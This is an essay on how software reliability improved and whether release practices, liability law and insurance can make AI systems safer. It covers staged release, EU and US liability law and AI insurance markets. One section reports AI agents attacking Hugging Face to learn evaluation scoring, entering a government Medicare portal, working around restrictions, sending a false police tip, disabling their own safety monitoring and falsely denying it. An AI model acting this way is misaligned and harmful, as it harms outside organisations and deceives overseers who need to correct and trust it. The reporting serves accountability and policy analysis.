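A fix prevents failures only after customers install it. Gray noted that bugs with available fixes caused a high percentage of Tandem's outages, which suggests installing every fix immediately. But early faults in new products caused a third of all the failures, a reason to leave systems unchanged. Most customers waited for the next major release to install fixes.

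Automatic updates removed much of the delay in getting fixes to users. In 2007, reports to the error service showed that one type of processor was crashing far more often than its maker knew. The maker sent a correction through Windows Update, and within two days the number of reports had dropped to 20 per cent of its peak. A bad update spreads just as fast, so suppliers learned to release new versions in stages. Microsoft first gave Office 2010 to 9,000 of its own staff. Within three weeks, its programmers had fixed the bugs behind more than 22 per cent of the reports, and they kept fixing bugs for another three weeks before letting customers try the software.

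A defect that affects one user in 10,000 during such a trial has a 59 per cent chance of showing up among 9,000 people. For a defect that affects one in a million, the chance is under 1 per cent, although it would affect about 1,000 computers in a billion. Staged release therefore protects customers best against common failures. CrowdStrike did not stage the release of its faulty configuration file. If it had started with 1 per cent of its customers' computers, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

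Many bug fixes are wrong. Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied several large operating systems in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* and found that at least 14.8 to 24.4 per cent of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39 per cent of the fixes were incorrect. The programmers often didn't know the code well, and 27 per cent of the incorrect fixes came from someone who had never worked on the file before.

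Regression tests, which programmers rerun after every change, catch some of these mistakes, but Hoare had heard that such tests exercised less than 30 per cent of the code. Suppose a supplier fixes 100 defects that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, which prevents one failure every 50 years. If one of the fixes introduces a defect that causes a failure once a year, the supplier has added 50 times as many failures as it removed. On a safety-critical system one bad fix can do unlimited damage, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule out such a fix except to run the corrected program for a long time.

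Repair in use works best when failures are frequent enough to find, visible enough to report, and mild enough to survive. It also relies on customers coming across defects by accident, whereas an attacker can search for a defect that would appear once in 5,000 years of normal use and trigger it immediately.

### Whether AI developers can learn from failures

Frontier developers have many users and release new models often. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If each of OpenAI's users asks ten questions a week, a failure that occurs once in a billion questions will occur about 12 times a week, so users will encounter it sooner than any team of testers could.

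Someone still has to recognise the failure, which is harder with an AI model than it was with Windows. A computer can detect a crash, but a model that gives bad medical advice keeps running, and the user may believe the advice. Even when users complain, the same fault may have produced different answers to different questions. Developers can't trace those reports to a shared line of code, so they can't count them as Microsoft counted crashes. Retraining the model may also fail to remove the fault.

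Failures by AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, are easier to detect because logs record what the agents do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

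Staged release protects the public less well if an AI system can harm outsiders during testing. When Office crashed on Microsoft employees' computers, customers were safe because they didn't have it yet. But OpenAI's agents harmed an outside organisation while they were still being tested.

Another OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government and reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay (Fortune, 2026, *'Expressed my disappointment'*). Emails and texts described in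 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show further delays within the government.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Anthropic also disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one version of Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

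Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restriction limits the damage without removing the fault, like the audits in the telephone exchanges Hoare described. The precaution is sensible, but customers buy agents partly for their ability to use the internet, so Anthropic can't apply the same safety margin to the product.

Agents can also interfere with the monitoring that developers need to learn from failures. Microsoft rarely faced this problem when its error service collected reports from crashing programs. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

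### Reporting deadlines and air accident investigation

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and that New York's law will allow 72 hours. OpenAI took 84 days over the Medicare breach, far longer than either limit, but California's law, SB 53, would probably not have applied because it mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a higher risk of catastrophe. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident also doesn't address slow detection, which was part of the problem in Philadelphia.

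Airlines in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of some incidents that hurt nobody, such as a failure of the flight controls. The board then sends its own investigators, whereas an AI developer mostly investigates itself or chooses which outsiders can investigate. Findings about one flight can lead to changes across a whole fleet, as happened with the Airbus recall after the JetBlue incident.

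Air accident investigations do not always lead to a fix in time to prevent another crash. Boeing was still working on a fix for MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, when a second plane crashed less than five months after the first. An AI developer can withdraw a model in a day, but only if it knows that something has gone wrong and is willing to act.

Companies may also be less open if their disclosures can be used against them in court. US law keeps the safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for manufacturers and airlines to cooperate. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other developers may now be more careful about what they publish.

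## Liability for defective software and AI

A company that fears lawsuits may say less about its failures, but it also has a stronger reason to prevent them. People who credit liability with making products safer argue that a maker invests in safety when it has to pay for the harm its failures cause. Suppose a maker could spend $1 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 million harm by two percentage points. On average the precaution prevents $2 million of harm, so a maker that bears the whole loss will buy it. A maker that bears only a tenth of the loss would spend $1 million to save $200,000, so it will skip the precaution if it cares only about profit. The maker breaks even when it bears half the loss.

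Defects can cost the maker money even without a lawsuit, because angry customers leave and the maker has to pay for support calls and repairs. If these costs come to half the harm, the maker in this example will buy the precaution even if nobody can sue. Liability matters most when the victims are not customers, or when customers can't tell which product is safer before they buy.

The rule courts apply also matters. Under negligence, a maker pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate rule for AI agents if even reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Suppose a careful firm's agents still cause an average of $100 of harm each per year. Under negligence, the firm owes nothing, whether it runs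 a thousand agents or a million. If it had to pay for all the harm, a million agents would cost it $100 million a year, and it would have a reason to run fewer.

### How software makers escaped

Software makers mostly avoided both rules, first through their licences. A typical licence disclaims any promise that the program works and limits damages to a small sum, often the program's price. In 1993 a construction company, M.A. Mortenson, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the licence's limit on damages in 2000.

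Such limits can leave a software maker liable for only a small part of the loss. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty file in July 2024 at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions, which is less than 2 per cent of Delta's estimate. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, so the cap may not hold.

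US courts generally refuse damages under tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, when a defective product costs its buyer money without injuring anyone or damaging other property. That leaves the buyer with the contract, where the licence protects the maker. Most software failures cause only a loss of time, money or data, so the licence terms and the tort rule together blocked most claims.

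Lawyers also doubted that software was a product, and strict liability applies only to products. In 1991 a US appeals court rejected claims from two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but they said software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different, which left the question open for decades.

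### What the record of near-immunity shows

Much consumer software improved anyway. The average time between Windows failures rose tenfold, and memory-safety flaws in Android fell sharply, although neither Microsoft nor Google had much reason to expect that users would win damages for a crash. Liability therefore can't have been the main cause. Competition and the cost of supporting unhappy customers are more likely causes.

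Defenders of liability reply that hardly anyone tried it. Software improved without it, but that doesn't show that liability would have failed, and improvement might have come sooner with it. This argument is fairly strong for security, because buyers can't easily judge it and an attack on one computer often harms other people. Memory-safety flaws were still causing most of Chromium's vulnerabilities more than thirty years after the Internet Worm. But Microsoft, which was just as immune from liability, halved the rate of critical vulnerabilities between two versions of Windows Server.

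Software that injures people is a better test, because licences protect its makers much less. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash in which a Camry accelerated out of control, killing one woman and injuring another. Experts who had studied Toyota's source code testified that a software fault could have left the throttle open. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. Toyota then began to settle hundreds of similar cases.

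NASA engineers had earlier looked for an electronic cause of such accidents for the US safety regulator and found none, so the verdict doesn't settle what caused the crash. The lawsuit did let outside experts examine code that customers could never have seen. But without defect rates from before and after the verdict, we can't tell whether it made Toyota's software safer.

Medical devices are a less encouraging case. Their makers faced injury claims in the 1990s, yet recalls for faulty firmware were becoming more frequent. In 2008, the US Supreme Court blocked most such claims over the highest-risk devices because the federal regulator had approved them, but that ruling came too late to explain the poor record of the 1990s.

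The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010, citing studies of several products, that for many widely sold products liability adds little to the pressure from customers and regulators. Liability looks like a weak explanation for past gains in software reliability. It could do more for AI, because many of the potential victims are not customers.

### The European Union's new directive

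The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left the status of software uncertain. The new law treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The maker can't exclude its liability to the victim by contract, and national governments can't cap that liability.

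The directive removes two of the ways American software companies avoid liability, the licence and the doubt about whether software is a product, but it still excludes purely financial loss. Claimants can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Companies can't claim for their own losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes an AI agent from JPMorgan whose clients bear any losses it makes. Under the directive, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

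The rules on evidence could matter most for AI. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective. It will also presume a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. A person suing over an AI system need not explain its inner workings. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

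Makers also remain responsible after the sale. Normally a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later, but not if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the owner didn't install an available update, a court can reduce or refuse damages. A product that changes substantially, including through an AI system's continuous learning, counts as a new product, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims.

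A maker isn't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence could be very useful to AI developers. A developer might argue that nobody could have found the fault that made a neural network give a particular harmful answer. But the European Union says in the directive's preamble that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile this statement with the defence. They might reasonably hold that a developer who knows a model behaves unpredictably has already discovered the defect.

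The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Member states must write it into national law by 9 December. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had prepared drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

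National differences will also affect claims. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany will keep it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make the presumptions for complex cases easier to obtain, and courts may find that wording incompatible with the directive. A model released before the deadline stays under the old law unless its developer substantially changes it. Developers replace models often, so most people should be using models covered by the new rules fairly soon.

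The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security duties directly. It covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, but leaves out many purely online services. From 11 September 2026, makers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

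The two laws reinforce each other. The Cyber Resilience Act adds a duty to supply updates, which the directive doesn't impose. If a product doesn't meet the act's security rules and someone is hurt as a result, the claimant can use the breach to establish a presumption that the product was defective.

### Harm during testing

The new directive would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because Hugging Face is a company and the data were for professional use. OpenAI was also still testing the agents, and a maker isn't liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

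In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, which might have helped some victims by making fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify regulation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

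In October 2026, the Parliament split over reviving the idea. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. However, parts of the act are still not in force, and it doesn't compensate people who are harmed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has himself suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

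### Chatbots in American courts

The United States has no general liability law for AI, so judges are applying older rules. In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot, took his own life. The company argued that the chatbot was a service and that users had a constitutional right to receive its speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that its output was protected speech.

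The judge decided only that the claims could go ahead, and no jury considered them because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. It was therefore premature for a Politico journalist, quoted in teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), to call the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". Courts have also disagreed about how to classify similar technology. A California judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product. A federal judge in the same state later refused to classify social media platforms as a whole and examined each disputed feature separately.

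The feature-by-feature approach suits chatbots quite well. A family can't easily show which of a model's billions of numbers led to a harmful reply, but it can ask why the company didn't end a conversation about suicide or alert someone. In many US courts, people who sue over a defective design have to propose a feasible safer one, and a filter or an alarm is easier to describe than a better neural network.

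In February 2026 the Superior Court of California in San Francisco grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI released it without adequate testing. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. In three Florida suits over a 2025 mass shooting at a university, it argued that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If judges accept this argument, claimants will mostly have to prove negligence or deception.

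A federal judge has also refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. The judge was deciding whether the case should wait for related ones in state courts, so the ruling doesn't show whether the claim is strong.

### State attorneys general and Congress

State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Eight more states filed suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge in those eight is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Such suits are easier to win than product claims in one respect, since the state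 can point to what the company said and need not show exactly how the model works. They are also a weaker incentive for safety, because a company can reduce its risk of losing either by making its product safer or by promising less.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored warning signs. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified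 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every major lab has identified the problem, that is a reason to think it was foreseeable.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer, if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers. Neither sum depends on how much harm the agents did, so the court order is probably the more important part of the case.

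Four non-profits filed a broader suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also asks for a court order and cites incidents at several companies. Unlike the state, private groups that sue under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone could sue to stop an AI catastrophe before it happens.

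Congress could settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a few months earlier, would protect developers from some suits over professional use of their systems if the developers published enough information about those systems. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a later push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability, which they argue would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

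### Proving the cause

Even a strict law does little if victims can't prove what harmed them. The European presumptions reduce this problem, as do complaints about missing safeguards, but neither settles whether the chatbot's words changed what a person did. In one of the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and that no warning it owed anyone could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

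When courts have only statistical evidence of causation, a developer may pay for none of the harm its product caused, or for more than it caused. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 vulnerable people have a mental health crisis in a given year, and a badly designed chatbot raises this to 15. Among 10 million such users there will be 1,500 crises, 500 of them caused by the chatbot, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular crisis is one in three. If courts require each claimant to show that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, and have only these figures, every claimant loses and the developer pays nothing. If the chatbot instead raised the rate to 21 in 100,000, it would cause 1,100 of 2,100 crises. Every claimant would then win, and the developer would pay for all 2,100.

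Conversation logs can improve on such averages because they show what the chatbot said to a particular person and when. Most victims of a drug or a chemical never get evidence this good. But the developer usually holds the logs, so their usefulness to a victim depends largely on whether a court can make the developer hand them over.

### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. A $200 million precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $25 million. A company that cares only about money won't buy it, even under a perfect system of strict liability. Its managers may care about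 much more than money, though, and might be among the victims.

The European Union allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme helps victims, but it gives companies no more reason to be careful unless riskier companies pay more into it. Insurance can also give companies a reason to be careful if premiums depend on risk.

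The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. If a near miss had a one in 1,000 chance of turning into a $1 trillion disaster, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion while it still had the money. But nobody knows this probability for an event such as the Hugging Face attack, and experts for each side would give very different figures. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If the near miss did $1 million of damage, a court would usually have to keep punitive damages below $10 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the $1 billion Weil's approach would require.

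## Insurance as a private regulator

An insurer has to price the risk of an accident before it happens, while a court decides what a company owes afterwards. Advocates of insurance as a private regulator argue that this gives insurers a reason to inspect their customers, set conditions for cover and charge risky customers more. Insurers also have less reason to be lenient than the laboratories that certified products under the Common Criteria, because an insurer that misjudges a customer has to pay the claim.

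The classic example is steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1866 a group of engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers inspected a boiler before the company would cover it and kept inspecting it afterwards, so much of the premium paid for prevention. In the 1890s fire insurers began to fund Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods.

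In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist start with the mutual fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in Philadelphia in 1752, which rewarded safer building. A report from the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, adds that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. States and cities still turn its model codes into law, and insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them.

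*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) also gives insurers part of the credit for large declines in road deaths and workplace injuries. American road deaths per mile fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century, while insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers pay for injuries and insurers sent in safety engineers. But roads, machines and medicine improved over the same years, and governments passed safety laws, so these figures don't show how much insurers contributed. Trout also has an interest in the argument because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which Dattani and Kvist founded to sell AI insurance.

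### From loss records to behaviour

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar workshops, half of which have sprinklers. It knows from its records that 2 per cent of the workshops without sprinklers burn down each year, compared with 1 per cent of those with them, and that a fire costs $500,000. The expected annual loss for each workshop is $10,000 without sprinklers and $5,000 with them. The insurer adds 30 per cent for expenses and profit, which makes the premiums $13,000 and $6,500. If sprinklers cost $4,000 a year, an owner who installs them saves a net $2,500 a year.

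This works only if the insurer can tell which workshops have working sprinklers. If it can't, it has to charge everyone the average, $9,750, and an owner who installs sprinklers pays $4,000 and saves nothing. An owner with no insurance would install them, because they prevent $5,000 of expected losses a year. Insurance with a flat premium can therefore make people less careful than they would be without insurance, an effect economists call moral hazard.

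Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, monitor the customer during the year, or refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that these efforts are most likely to outweigh moral hazard when customers had too little reason to be careful in the first place.

For example, suppose half the damage from each fire falls on neighbouring buildings, and the owner never has to pay for it. Sprinklers then save an uninsured owner only $2,500 a year, which isn't enough to justify the cost. But an insurer that covers the whole street saves the full $5,000. It can offer the owner a discount of $4,500 for installing sprinklers, and both are better off. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, because a disaster could harm far more people than they could compensate,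 and competitors share the benefit of any safety research they pay for.

### Cyber insurance from 2002 to 2022

The nearest precedent for AI insurance is cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and computer attacks. Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, find the history of cyber insurance discouraging in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025).

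In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data, partly because thieves had broken into a state data centre and taken information about thousands of state employees. Once people could find out that a company had lost their data, they sued, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. A 2015 study put those costs at an average of $1.07 million per breach, slightly more than the cost of detecting and investigating the breach.

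In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to a roundtable on how to make the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to customers who adopted them, as they had done for buildings. Insurers could also change their terms every year, much faster than a government could change a regulation.

The market grew, but most insurers based their premiums on a company's revenue and industry instead of its security, so a company that spent more on security usually paid the same. Insurers also relied on questionnaires where a boiler insurer would have sent an engineer. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

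Insurers could have inspected more thoroughly, but customers and their brokers preferred light checks, and an insurer that insisted on more might lose them to a competitor. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that insurers often failed to learn even from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because people suing the customer could use the record as evidence.

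Attackers also kept changing their methods, so past losses were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment, rose far more than insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They had also been reimbursing ransoms, and CSIS notes criticism that this helped finance further attacks. In 2022, a decade after the roundtable, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

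### Whether insurers' demands reduced attacks

Trout replies that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, and most require some of the same controls, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard. This is plausible, because the threat of losing cover can change a company's behaviour even if better security earns no discount. But security agencies and software suppliers were also promoting multi-factor authentication, so insurers may only have sped up its adoption.

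Evidence that these controls reduce losses is limited. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their cyber claims. Companies that used multi-factor authentication throughout were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, while those that automatically applied secure settings to all their computers were nearly six times less likely.

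Marsh sells cyber insurance and security advice, so it benefits from such findings. The comparison also wasn't an experiment. Companies that apply secure settings everywhere are probably careful in other ways, which would make the settings look more effective than they are.

Trout also argues that crude premiums can do some good. If the premium rises with a company's size or the scale of its operations, the company has a reason to do less of the risky activity, but not to do it more carefully. For AI, such premiums might slow deployment, but they would not reward a developer whose model was safer than a rival's of the same size.

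For the history of software, a bigger limitation is that cyber insurance mostly covers software's users, not its makers. A hospital might get a lower premium by installing updates promptly, but the company that wrote the faulty code doesn't pay more when someone attacks the hospital. Software makers buy insurance against claims from their customers, but their licences already limit those claims. Insurers could influence makers indirectly if customers switched to safer products to get cheaper cover, but premiums based on revenue give customers no reason to switch.

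In addition, telephone exchanges and Tandem's computers were already reliable when the first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s. Insurance therefore explains very little of why software became more reliable, though it has probably improved how some companies protect their systems.

### AI insurance in late 2026

Most insurers' first response to AI has been to exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that the wording covers any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code, which includes every frontier model.

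According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because someone suing it alleged that it had used AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading in general and professional liability policies, and that most businesses hadn't checked their policies.

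An exclusion gives a business a reason to use less AI but not to use it more safely, because no precaution will restore the cover. Specialist policies come closer to the boiler model. Munich Re, a German insurer, has offered one since 2018. It agrees with the customer on an acceptable error rate for a particular AI system and pays if the system does worse. AIUC requires customers to meet its own standard, AIUC-1, and has outside evaluators test the customers' AI agents every quarter.

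The amounts insured are small, with AIUC covering up to $50 million per customer and another specialist, Armilla, up to $25 million. In November the cyber insurer Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses that use AI agents (Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026)). Most of these policies are too new for claims records to show whether their conditions make AI safer. Many customers are companies that use AI rather than develop it, so insurers could again have little influence over developers, though AIUC does cover one, the voice company ElevenLabs.

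Frontier developers can't buy nearly as much cover as they might need. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Financial Times, October 2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though a second source said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. Insurance didn't cover all of that settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

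Low limits also weaken the insurer's reason to inspect. If a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, an insurer that covers at most $300 million expects to lose $300,000 a year from that disaster. It can't justify spending more than that on prevention, although the total expected harm is $1 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves, possibly through a captive, an insurance company owned by its only customer. A captive can set money aside for claims, and the developer still has a reason to avoid losses because the money is its own. But then no outsider with money at stake inspects the developer.

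### Why one fault could cause thousands of claims

Insurers can normally predict their total losses much better than the losses of any one customer. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who use AI, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay out $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, payments will exceed $130 million in fewer than one year in 500, so annual premiums totalling $130 million will almost always cover them.

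Now suppose all the customers rely on the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in it costs each of them $1 million. The insurer's average loss is still $100 million a year, but it will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the model fails, which is 77 years of premiums. Adding more customers makes that loss larger instead of spreading the risk.

Real customers use several models in different ways, so their losses would be only partly linked. But a few companies supply most of the leading models, and Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers couldn't afford one mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Cyber losses can be linked too, since many companies share Windows, a cloud provider or security software such as CrowdStrike's. CSIS therefore draws too sharp a contrast between AI and cyber risk when it says it thinks a cyber breach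 usually stays within one organisation. Cyber insurers dealt with the danger of linked losses by limiting how much cover they sold and often excluding attacks by foreign states.

Shared models do give an insurer one advantage, because finding a serious fault in one and getting the developer to fix it would protect thousands of customers at once. The insurer would need access to the model to do this, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public tests left insurers unable to judge what frontier models could do.

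### Compulsory cover and government backstops

Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophic risks, which they now avoid. Because they can't spread the risk of a catastrophe, their only way to control such losses is to model the danger, monitor the customer and insist on safeguards. Nuclear power is the main example. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' figure proved to be the right order of magnitude.

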